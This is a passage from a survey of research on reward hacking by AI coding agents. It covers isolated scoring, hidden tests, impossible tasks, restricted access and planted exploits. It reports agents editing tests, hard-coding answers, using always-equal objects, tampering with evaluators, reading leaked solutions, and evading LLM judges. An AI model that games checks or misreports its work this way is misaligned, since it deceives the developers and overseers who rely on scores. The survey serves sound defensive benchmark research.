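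In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by moving the boundary and attacking the result. Their system, SplitBench, separates running the tests from judging their results. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies the files the agent changed into a fresh container with no network access. A small program there runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs. A scoring program outside the container holds the expected answers and compares the outputs with them.

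In one task, for instance, the agent must extend a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The container receives the expression but not the answer. If the agent's code takes over the container, it can return any output, including a message that all tests passed, but only "ace" will pass.

Coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design (68 of 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of 113 from DeepSWE) at a median cost of about $10 each. The old and new scoring functions agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons on the same honest attempts. Most of the tasks that did not convert require a running service, special privileges or a target speed, so SplitBench does not solve KernelBench's timing problems.

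The original scoring functions accepted 230 of 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. The admission rule guaranteed SplitBench's zero, because the converting agents wrote the attacks during the conversion and Houlamy and colleagues admitted a task only if it rejected all of its attacks.

Their later experiment is better evidence. They told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each converted task without solving it, once given a description of the design and once given the scoring code as well. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the 307 that finished, 64 passed, none of them through a flaw in SplitBench itself. The instructions forbade some attacks, including escaping from the container, so the experiment did not test the isolation technology.

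| Why the attempt passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 47 |
| The answers were already public | 12 |
| The agent's code produced the right values without the required program | 3 |
| The conversion contained a mistake | 2 |

In one of the 47, the agent had to count the pieces of text in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so the agent wrote every number below ten million. This is an example of weak string matching from the Berkeley list, and moving the boundary does not fix it. In one of the two mistaken conversions, a comment in the scoring code revealed the best move in a chess puzzle.

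Zheng and colleagues reached a similar result by working out which recorded exploits in 178 task packages would have been impossible under each of six isolation measures. Running the scoring function in a separate environment would have protected 82% to 95% of the packages exposed to each of four problems: hidden information that the agent could see, trusted files that it could change, unauthorised material that reached the scoring function, and scores from an untrusted source. None of the six measures would have helped when the scoring function treated an error as a pass or when its criteria were too weak. The estimate covers only the routes that agents took, and they might have looked for others if those had been closed.

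A separate container is also not enough if the verdict depends on the agent's code. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof. The scoring function rebuilt the project in its own environment, but the submission included a setting that turned off part of the check, and a false proof passed. Zeng and colleagues also run their scoring functions in a separate container, and they found that many of their hardened tasks still had an exploit.

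Redesign therefore seems necessary where the agent can write its own result, but it has to cover everything the verdict depends on. The designer also still has the older problem of writing tests that only a real solution can pass.

### What an audit can't show

BenchJack shows that an agent could have gotten a near-perfect score, but it does not show that any published score is false. Wang and colleagues did not test whether models use these exploits in ordinary runs, and they acknowledge that some might be hard for models to build. In terms of the earlier equation, an audit measures how easily an exploit succeeds but not how often an agent tries one.

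An agent can solve a vulnerable task honestly. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to work out which records in a telecom company's data referred to the same entity, and the correct groupings were available online. One agent built a program that inferred the groupings from the supplied data, another downloaded them, and both got full marks. An audit would rightly flag the task, but telling the two runs apart requires evidence from the runs themselves.

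Zheng and colleagues also had people review 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000, and found reward hacking in 314. The sample was not random and included exploits that someone had prompted, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat. Agents that cheated usually did some legitimate work first, and the median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run. Among exploits whose cause reviewers could identify, the most common cause was that the agent could alter something the scoring function relied on. The same weakness was behind many of BenchJack's largest exploits.

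The reviewers could not assign a cause to 43% of the cases. In about half of those, the agent had tried to exploit something that never affected the score. Agents also miss some exploits that an auditor would find.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) starts from recorded runs instead of the benchmark's code. It identifies passes that the agent did not earn, traces the information that made them possible, repairs the task and judges new attempts by the same standard. The repairs therefore target flaws that agents have used. The method cannot find a flaw until an agent has used it, and by then the false score may already be on a leaderboard.

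## ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and SpecBench: hidden tests and impossible tasks

Isolation keeps an agent from tampering with the result, but it does not help if bad work can pass the tests, which is how most of the successful attacks on SplitBench worked. An agent that can see the tests can also write code that handles only those cases. The usual defence is to score the code on tests the agent hasn't seen.

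Suppose an agent has to write a function that identifies leap years, and it can see three tests: 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2025 (no). A function that returns "yes" only for 2024 passes all three. It would fail a hidden test for 2028 but pass one for 1900, which was not a leap year. The function that would fail the 1900 test is one written by an honest programmer who thought that every fourth year was a leap year.

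| Function | Visible tests | Hidden test: 2028 | Hidden test: 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for 2024 only | pass | fail | pass |
| "Yes" for every multiple of four | pass | pass | fail |
| Full calendar rule | pass | pass | pass |

### How often ordinary tests accept wrong code

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept a wrong patch. For each of 49 tasks, Rajan gave a language model the issue report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and asked for patches that would pass without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference solution on 6 to 12 inputs and counted the task as hackable if the results differed. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 tasks (22.4%), and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. One patch applied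 encryption settings only to the file names used in the test.

The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what counts as wrong, since two good repairs can behave differently on inputs the issue doesn't cover. Counting only errors on inputs stated in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0% without the reference solution, which an ordinary agent would not see. The 49 tasks come from two of SWE-bench's 12 projects.

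Agents also write wrong patches that pass the tests without being asked to. Rajan examined 873 runs from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. The model's developers had kept only runs that passed the tests. In 19.4% of these runs, the patch behaved differently from the reference solution on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, including one that removed security checks from a login service. No person checked these verdicts, and two further model reviews put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%.

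### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the specification

Rajan had to show separately that each passing patch was wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that step by making the tests contradict the written specification. A language model altered tests from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. A "one-off" change makes one expected answer wrong, such as by requiring 3 when the correct count is 2. A "conflicting" change adds a test that requires a different answer for the same input. An agent that follows the specification fails, so any pass counts as cheating.

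The agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to edit the tests or fit their code to them. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

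Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a test's input, code that counted its calls so it could answer differently the second time, and objects that compared equal to anything, a trick o3 had also used in METR's tasks. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with Opus 4.1 and left the other tricks available. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their work.

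Instructions also affected cheating rates, far more on contest problems than on SWE-bench. The table shows these rates on the conflicting tasks before and after each change.

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | not given |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | not given | 55% → 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

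The option to stop did little harm to performance on the original, solvable tasks. Ordinary benchmarks could also offer it, so that their designers learn which tests agents flag as faulty.

Because the cheating runs are known in advance, ImpossibleBench can also measure how well LLM judges detect them. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one run, Opus 4.1 made Django give priority to the outdated settings that the fix was meant to replace, and the judge accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) studies reward hacking in command-line tasks, partly because evaluators otherwise depend on judges that read transcripts afterwards.

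Having a model write the altered tests takes little effort, but some of them are defective. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini discarded a SWE-bench test if the original repair or an empty patch passed it. That check can't detect a test file that doesn't run, because every patch fails it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, excluded 16% of the one-off and 19% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks for faults of this kind. An agent can hardly pass such a task without editing the test file, so the faults probably lowered the published pass rates. A pass also doesn't quite prove cheating, since a few agents passed without seeing the tests, apparently by writing code flexible enough to satisfy unexpected ones.

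### EvilGenie: three detectors and human review

*EvilGenie*, by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, mostly uses problems that an agent can solve honestly. It places 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in folders where the agent can edit everything, including the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They compared three ways of detecting reward hacking: the hidden tests, LLM judges that read the final code, and a check for edits to the test files. People reviewed the cases that any of the three flagged.

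On the 145 problems with sound tests, blatant cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI hard-coded no answers but altered the test script once. A further 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions were heuristics, such as a program that solved small inputs correctly and returned 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics separately because they may be the best an agent could manage.

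Nine solutions to these problems passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a case, three were heuristics and two were cheats. Three more heuristics passed every hidden test. Some attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests, so the hidden tests weren't needed to catch them. The judges did better than the hidden tests. GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 made no errors. The check for edited files mainly caught Gemini deleting the tests after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

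However, the evidence for the judges is thin. The 308 solutions used to compare them included only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not read every solution that all the detectors had cleared, so a cheat that fooled every detector would probably not appear in the error rates. Contest solutions are also short, and ImpossibleBench's judges did much worse on larger projects. Gabor and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as a first filter in large studies, since they cost less than a judge and are less vulnerable to prompt injection.

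### Do impossible tasks provoke cheating?

Gabor and colleagues consider reward hacking on solvable problems more worrying than on impossible ones. They also point out that ImpossibleBench counts correcting a wrong test as cheating, although a user might welcome the correction. Their results suggest that faulty tests lead to cheating. Nine of EvilGenie's problems had tests that rejected correct answers or required wrong ones, and Codex hard-coded answers to four of them, or 44%, compared with 0.7% of the others.

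*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested how models handle conflicts between tests and specifications, using 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 runs each. The cheating rates for the other models were 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 69% for both Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3, 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the instructions also said that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 runs.

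Adding a sentence to the instructions can also increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) forbade agents to cheat on a faulty test, and 4 of 68 did so anyway. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

Some of this behaviour is therefore a choice between conflicting instructions, and whether it misleads anyone depends on what the agent reports. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, so a user could have corrected the test. Gemini never clearly explained the conflict. But ambiguity cannot explain all of the cheating, because ImpossibleBench's strict instructions specified what to do about a faulty test and GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Ozer and Nti's tasks were small, like the contest problems on which strict instructions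 also worked for GPT-5, so their remedy may be less effective in a large project.

An impossible goal does not always increase cheating, either. In *BAITBENCH*, where the shortcuts are optional, judges found reward hacking in 16.3% of solutions to a classification task with no signal to learn, compared with 82.5% in the task with the highest rate. Those tasks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the objection. ImpossibleBench's rates are useful for comparing defences, because the same tasks can be run with different instructions or different access to the tests, but they should not be read as the share of false passes on an ordinary benchmark.

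### SpecBench: the gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also uses solvable tasks, but much longer ones. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

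Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so they differed only on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for weaker models and longer tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One agent had to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program that managed the agent's attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

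Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts did not work together. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but this term is too strong. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, and they use an LLM judge to separate cheating from ordinary errors.

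One of SpecBench's cases supports them. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had fitted it to the visible tests. The compiler handled nearly all valid programs correctly but accepted invalid ones it should have rejected, which its development tests had never covered.

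The method is also laborious and expensive. Each task needs a reference solution and two sets of tests, 4,562 tests in all, and the agents' runs cost $38,904. Showing agents some of the harder tests is not a reliable substitute for hiding them. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

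### Why hidden tests added little in one study and much in another

EvilGenie's hidden tests were a random sample of the original tests, so they mostly checked the same behaviour as the visible ones, and a heuristic that passed one set often passed the other. SpecBench's hidden tests were designed to check combinations that the visible tests left out. Such combinations can fail in many more ways in long projects.

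The two studies also use hidden tests for different purposes. EvilGenie uses them to detect cheating, so a failure by an honest but slow program is a false alarm. A benchmark score should count that failure, because the program does not do what the task requires. A judge may also correctly find that an agent was honest even though its code is wrong, and passing that code would inflate the score. Hidden tests are therefore better suited to deciding the score, and judges to finding out why a run failed or how often agents cheat.

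### Stronger tests and what they cost

A fixed set of tests covers only the mistakes its writers expected. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an agent to write new tests after it sees each solution. The agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the solution may violate and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it, and a second agent rejects tests that demand something the instructions do not. In one task, the tests required one compressed file to be smaller than another but checked only their lengths. The agent solving the task had shortened the first file by cutting off its end, which left it unreadable. A better test would also try to decompress the file.

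Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. On DeepSWE, TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing runs, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 (0.9%). The two studies used different runs, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as wrong. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Rajan called a patch wrong only if three model reviews agreed, and describes its count as a lower bound. The real rate could be almost anywhere between the two figures until people label a sample of these cases.

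Auditing every run this way is expensive. A cheaper version from Yao and colleagues audits randomly chosen runs and applies each confirmed test to all other runs of the same task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the failures at 15.4% of the cost.

Manual repair takes longer. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers, who spent a total of 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks they repaired or discarded. Some weak tests still remained. Language models write tests quickly, but 61.9% of the tests Rajan had them write failed on the reference solution. An LLM judge then decided whether each new test blocked a known exploit, but 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check were wrong. Running every new test on both the reference solution and the exploit catches both kinds of error.

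Rajan also tried a check that needs no language model. It corrupts the reference solution's output, for instance by scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and tests whether the scoring function rejects the result. In 5 of 40 scientific tasks, the scoring function accepted clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations were missing. None of Rajan's single-attempt attacks had exploited these five tasks.

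Some tasks don't need test cases. In Countdown-Code, the agent has to combine given numbers to reach a target, so the scoring function can check the agent's expression against the original problem, and there are no expected outputs to memorise. Few software tasks can be checked this exactly.

### When hidden tests leak or agents can guess them

An agent that obtains the hidden tests, as one did in Cursor's study, can fit its code to them as easily as to visible ones. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends waiting until just before scoring to copy the tests into the sandbox, because the agent can generally read anything placed there earlier.

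Even tests that stay secret can be predictable. In one of Rajan's attacks, on a task about storing data in DNA, an attacker that had read the scoring code regenerated the secret text because the scoring function used a fixed random seed. In a cipher task, the hidden message came from sentences that the agent could read. Drawing new random inputs at scoring time, as the hardened version of KernelBench does, would prevent the first attack but not the second. The cipher task would need to take its messages from a source that the agent cannot see.

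*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* also proposes adding the test signatures to the prompt as a trial, to see whether agents succeed more often than expected. A large increase suggests that agents can pass by fitting their code to the tests. It could also mean that the instructions left out something an honest agent needed, so someone has to read the solutions before changing the task.

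ImpossibleBench does not need to keep its tests secret, since its agents normally see them. However, a model trained on its published tasks could learn to report those contradictions without becoming more honest elsewhere. SpecBench relies on its hidden tests staying secret, but Zhao and colleagues have released the benchmark, so future models may encounter those tests in training.

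## Two controlled trials of restricting the agent's access

Designers usually change several things at once when they repair a leaking benchmark, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Two studies from 2026 instead gave the same models the same tasks under different restrictions on what the agent could read or alter, and measured how much cheating remained.

### Two ways to inflate a machine-learning score

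In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had language models work as machine-learning engineers on three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, recognising objects in small photographs and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each task folder contains a training script, an evaluation script and the data, including test data. The agent edits files in the folder, and the benchmark then trains the model and runs the evaluation script to get a score. The score is meant to measure how the trained model handles new examples, so the training script should not use the test data.

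An agent can inflate this score in two ways. In evaluator tampering, it changes the code that calculates or reports the score. In train/test leakage, the training code reads the test data or its answers, so the finished model can repeat what it was trained on. The first is an example of what CAISI calls grader gaming and the second is an example of solution contamination, and they need different defences.

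Atinafu and Cohen lock the evaluator by calculating the score with a clean copy of the code, kept outside the agent's folder. They block the training code from opening the test files to prevent leakage. They tested each combination of these defences with scripted attacks that targeted both the evaluator and the test files in every run. Each condition had 120 runs with each of two language models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

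| Defence | Evaluator tampering | Train/test leakage | Either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both models gave the same results, as expected when a script chooses the attack. The defences worked as designed in the experiment, but a different attack might still succeed. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge, for example, that their file monitoring can miss reads by separate programs, and they suggest stricter isolation at the operating-system level.

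There were also 960 control runs in which the agent changed nothing. In 11 of them, the reported score differed from the recalculated one, but the detectors raised no false alarms because they also require evidence that someone altered the evaluator or read withheld data. A harder test would have included agents that make honest edits.

### Tampering in ordinary runs, and the cost of preventing it

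Atinafu and Cohen then let the models choose their own edits and prompted them only to improve the score. They tested two agent designs with each model, for a total of 240 runs per model and condition. The agents tried to alter the evaluator in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. About half of the runs without a locked evaluator ended with a compromised score. Locking the evaluator guaranteed that none did, because the benchmark then ignored the agent's version of the evaluation script.

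The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, both small and old by 2026 standards. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whether or not the model meant to cheat. The rate was the same for both models. The published figures pool the two agent designs, so one design could account for nearly all the tampering.

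The absence of leakage also does not carry over to stronger agents. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents train small language models, describes GPT-5.1 Codex Max training on evaluation data. Over 12 runs on a function-calling benchmark, this happened with three of the four models the agent was asked to improve. The data came from a public collection whose "train" section contained the evaluation questions, so the agent may have used them by mistake, and blocking local test files would not have prevented it.

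Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of ordinary runs by 25% to 31%. In control runs, where the agent made no edits, both defences together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen explain that agents that make edits trigger more evaluations, each of which needs extra checks and a trusted calculation. Part of the difference could come from the tampering itself, if an altered evaluation script finishes sooner than a real one. Blocking the test data alone added only a few per cent. Locking the evaluator would presumably add less time in a benchmark that scores each run only once, at the end.

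### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (RHB; Thaman, 2026) tested 13 stronger models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, on longer tasks from four families: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. An agent can receive a step as a separate task or work through a chain of up to seven tasks, in which later tasks depend on earlier results. In a chain on server logs, for instance, the agent identifies the period when something went wrong, extracts the requests from that period and matches them to the data they carried. Each model attempted 10 instances per family and 35 chains, with no network access and 15 minutes per task.

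Every run was judged separately for correctness and for cheating. A program outside the sandbox recalculated the answer to check the result. Fixed rules then checked the log of commands and file accesses for signs of cheating, such as reading leaked answers, altering the scoring code or making up an intermediate result to skip a step. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed cases.

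An agent can get the correct answer by cheating. In one task, o3 had to find certain request numbers in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a file of precomputed answers next to the task, copied them and finished in two calls. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task without cheating.

The baseline environment follows common practice in public benchmarks by leaving scoring scripts and other task-related files where the agent can access them. Thaman hardened it with four defences and also tested each one alone.

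| Defence | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through to later results | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step was really done | 4.4% |
| Access only to the files a step needs | 4.1% |
| Scoring outside the sandbox, with strict output formats and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Thaman summarises the combined effect as a fall of 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate. The original rate was therefore about 6.5% (5.7/0.877), and it fell to 0.8%.

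A single defence helped in Thaman's trial, although it did not change the overall result of Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks. Their script always tried both routes and needed only one to stay open, whereas an ordinary agent often tries one and may never look for another. Thaman's four defences also seem to have covered largely different exploits. If each had removed its own percentage of the cheating the others left, about 1.3% would have remained, slightly more than Thaman measured.

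The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after. Based on the number of runs, the margin of error on this difference is roughly 1.7 percentage points, so the defences may have lowered success by up to two points. This is still better evidence than most hardening studies offer, because it comes from 13 models attempting the tasks and not just from rerunning a reference solution.

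The baseline figure is less certain. Thaman describes 6.5% as the average across all models and tasks, but the rates listed for the 13 models average 4.6%. If the two averages cover different sets of runs, the size of the fall may depend on the mix of tasks.

### Related models, longer chains and harder tasks

RHB also compares two models that DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by RL. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in every task family. Their success rates were much closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%, so a large difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap in cheating. But RL was not the only difference in their training after the base stage, so Thaman calls the result an association.

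The paper lists V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for the four families, but these can't be simple shares of runs. Each family has ten instances of six steps, plus some of the 35 chains, so a single cheating run would already be more than 1%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but an error of that size would not remove a gap of 13 points.

Cheating also became more common as chains grew longer, and rose sharply at five tasks. Thaman points out that the fifth step in each family is the first that the agent cannot check for itself, because the scoring function uses hidden data. That may explain the jump, but length probably matters too. Chains of much simpler tasks, without this six-step structure, showed the same general trend at a lower level. Agents cheated in 2.3% of the five-task chains without the structure, compared with 8.1% of those with it.

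Harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, raised the cheating rate for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, o3 from 11.8% to 19.6% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. Neither Claude model's increase is significant on its own. Thaman concludes that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains manageable. But the median successful honest run also grew from 12 tool calls to 23, which gives an agent more chances to come across a shortcut, and the folders contained more decoy files. Difficulty itself may therefore not be the only cause, but a model that never cheats on an easy benchmark may still cheat on a harder one.

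Among models whose reasoning was visible, 72% of the cheating runs contained an explicit rationale, typically that the shortcut was more efficient. The sample passages in the paper's appendix are reconstructions, so they illustrate this pattern but are not evidence for it. A monitor that checked only for explicit rationales would miss the other 28% of cheating runs. RHB's own rules avoid this weakness because they rely on the agent's actions.

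### Agents that look for another way

Both trials show that an agent's access strongly affects how often it cheats successfully. Neither tests an agent that keeps looking for another way to cheat when one is blocked. Atinafu and Cohen used attacks set in advance, and Thaman's agents were trying to finish a task within 15 minutes, not to defeat the defences. An adaptive attacker, like the one that repeatedly broke the repaired KernelBench, would be a harder test.

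A study from NVIDIA shows how much agents can keep searching after a restriction. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, with later commits already removed from the sandbox. They switched the network on or off and, separately, added an instruction to work out a solution without using certain named sources. A panel of three LLM judges read the transcripts. The ranges cover the three models.

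| Condition | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed with a shortcut's help | All passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on | 61–90% | 36–72% | 81–90% |
| Network off | 59–91% | 15–26% | 71–77% |
| Network on, with the instruction | 10–14% | 3–6% | 73–77% |

Disconnecting the network made many shortcuts fail but hardly changed how often agents tried one. Some shortcuts still succeeded, probably in part because the judges also counted code that a model recalled from training. The instruction greatly reduced the attempts and lowered pass rates to about the same level as disconnecting the network did, which suggests that this level is close to what the models can do unaided. Instructions have been much less reliable in other studies, and Ludwig and colleagues regard theirs as an addition to isolation. The three models tested also served as the judges, though human reviewers agreed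 with them on 87.8% of the sampled attempts.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks from three large projects, including Linux, in a sandbox with no network access and no later version history, so there was no fix to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway on some tasks. When one place yielded nothing, agents often tried less obvious ones, mostly on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. It did nothing suspicious beyond checking installed software, which Gui considers ordinary work. But in Cursor's study, which allowed web access, the same model found the published fix in most of its runs. Its behaviour may depend on the setting, so Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem seems premature.

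### Planting exploits to measure cheating without a judge

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant exploits and have the software record when an agent uses one, so they don't need to rely on LLM judges. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. In some games, a hidden file contains the answer. Others have a deliberate bug that allows illegal moves. In two-player games, the agent can find its opponent's private instructions or a file that inserts text into what the opponent sees.

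Across 12 models, the average cheating rate, meaning the share of three-game series with at least one exploit, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate depended as much on the type of exploit as on the model. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but opened the hidden answer in only 10%.

Because the researchers control the exploit, they can also vary how hard it is to reach. In Wordle, they moved the answer from a location given in the prompt to deeper folders, and finally encrypted it. Cheating fell at each stage. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to find it, so hiding the answer can be enough to stop some models. In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, however, an agent that had cheated once almost always cheated again, presumably because it remembered where to look.

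*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 command-line tasks by placing the reference solution and tests in a folder that records every access. With no warning, five current models opened these files in 23% to 48% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions roughly halved the rate for four of them but raised it from 48% to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Forbidding the folder by name cut the rate to zero for three models, but GLM-5.2 still opened the files in 4.5% of runs and Gemini in 16.3%.

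A recorded access certainly happened, but it does not prove that the agent meant to cheat. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a planted bug by accident. In the command-line version, a notice in the folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The method also misses any exploit that the designers did not plant, so its rates are a lower bound on cheating in the broad sense, though they may overstate deliberate cheating.

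How often a model uses a planted exploit also can't be taken as a measure of how often it will use other kinds. The researchers ran four of the five models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, but none cheated on more than 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

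## Terminal-Bench: automated search for exploits and repair

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as writing a script, configuring a service or training a model. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name, and it is now a standard measure of coding agents. In September 2026 the leading entry on version 2.1 scored 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

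KernelBench uses the same scoring code for all its tasks, so one good repair can protect every task. In Terminal-Bench, each task has its own tests, and someone has to look for exploits in each set separately. Two 2026 papers, one by Zhong and colleagues in June and a sequel by Zeng and colleagues in October, automate this work with the attack-and-repair loop that hardened KernelBench.

### The leaderboard's integrity update

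The Terminal-Bench team had first tried to protect its leaderboard by inspecting runs. In April 2026, after the cases of cheating described earlier, it announced that an LLM judge would check every passing run in a submission for reward hacking. Submitters could dispute a verdict, and the team promised to publish the judge so that submitters could check their runs before uploading them. Agents may use the internet during a run, and most of the reward hacking came from agents that found solutions there.

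The team relies on automatic checks and reports from users to catch submitters who alter the benchmark. OpenBlock, for example, changed the time limits in an entry to the first version of Terminal-Bench. The company said it hadn't known this was forbidden, and soon submitted a new entry.

Adding a judge doesn't change the scoring function, so any exploit the judge misses still earns a pass. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge might miss by having GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious 3,632 cheating runs and 2,352 honest ones looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the cheating runs when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it saw just the commands and their results. METR had found that access to reasoning made little difference to its monitors. The difference may be larger here because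 the researchers had told these agents to cheat, so the agents had no reason to hide it.

### An audit of five benchmarks

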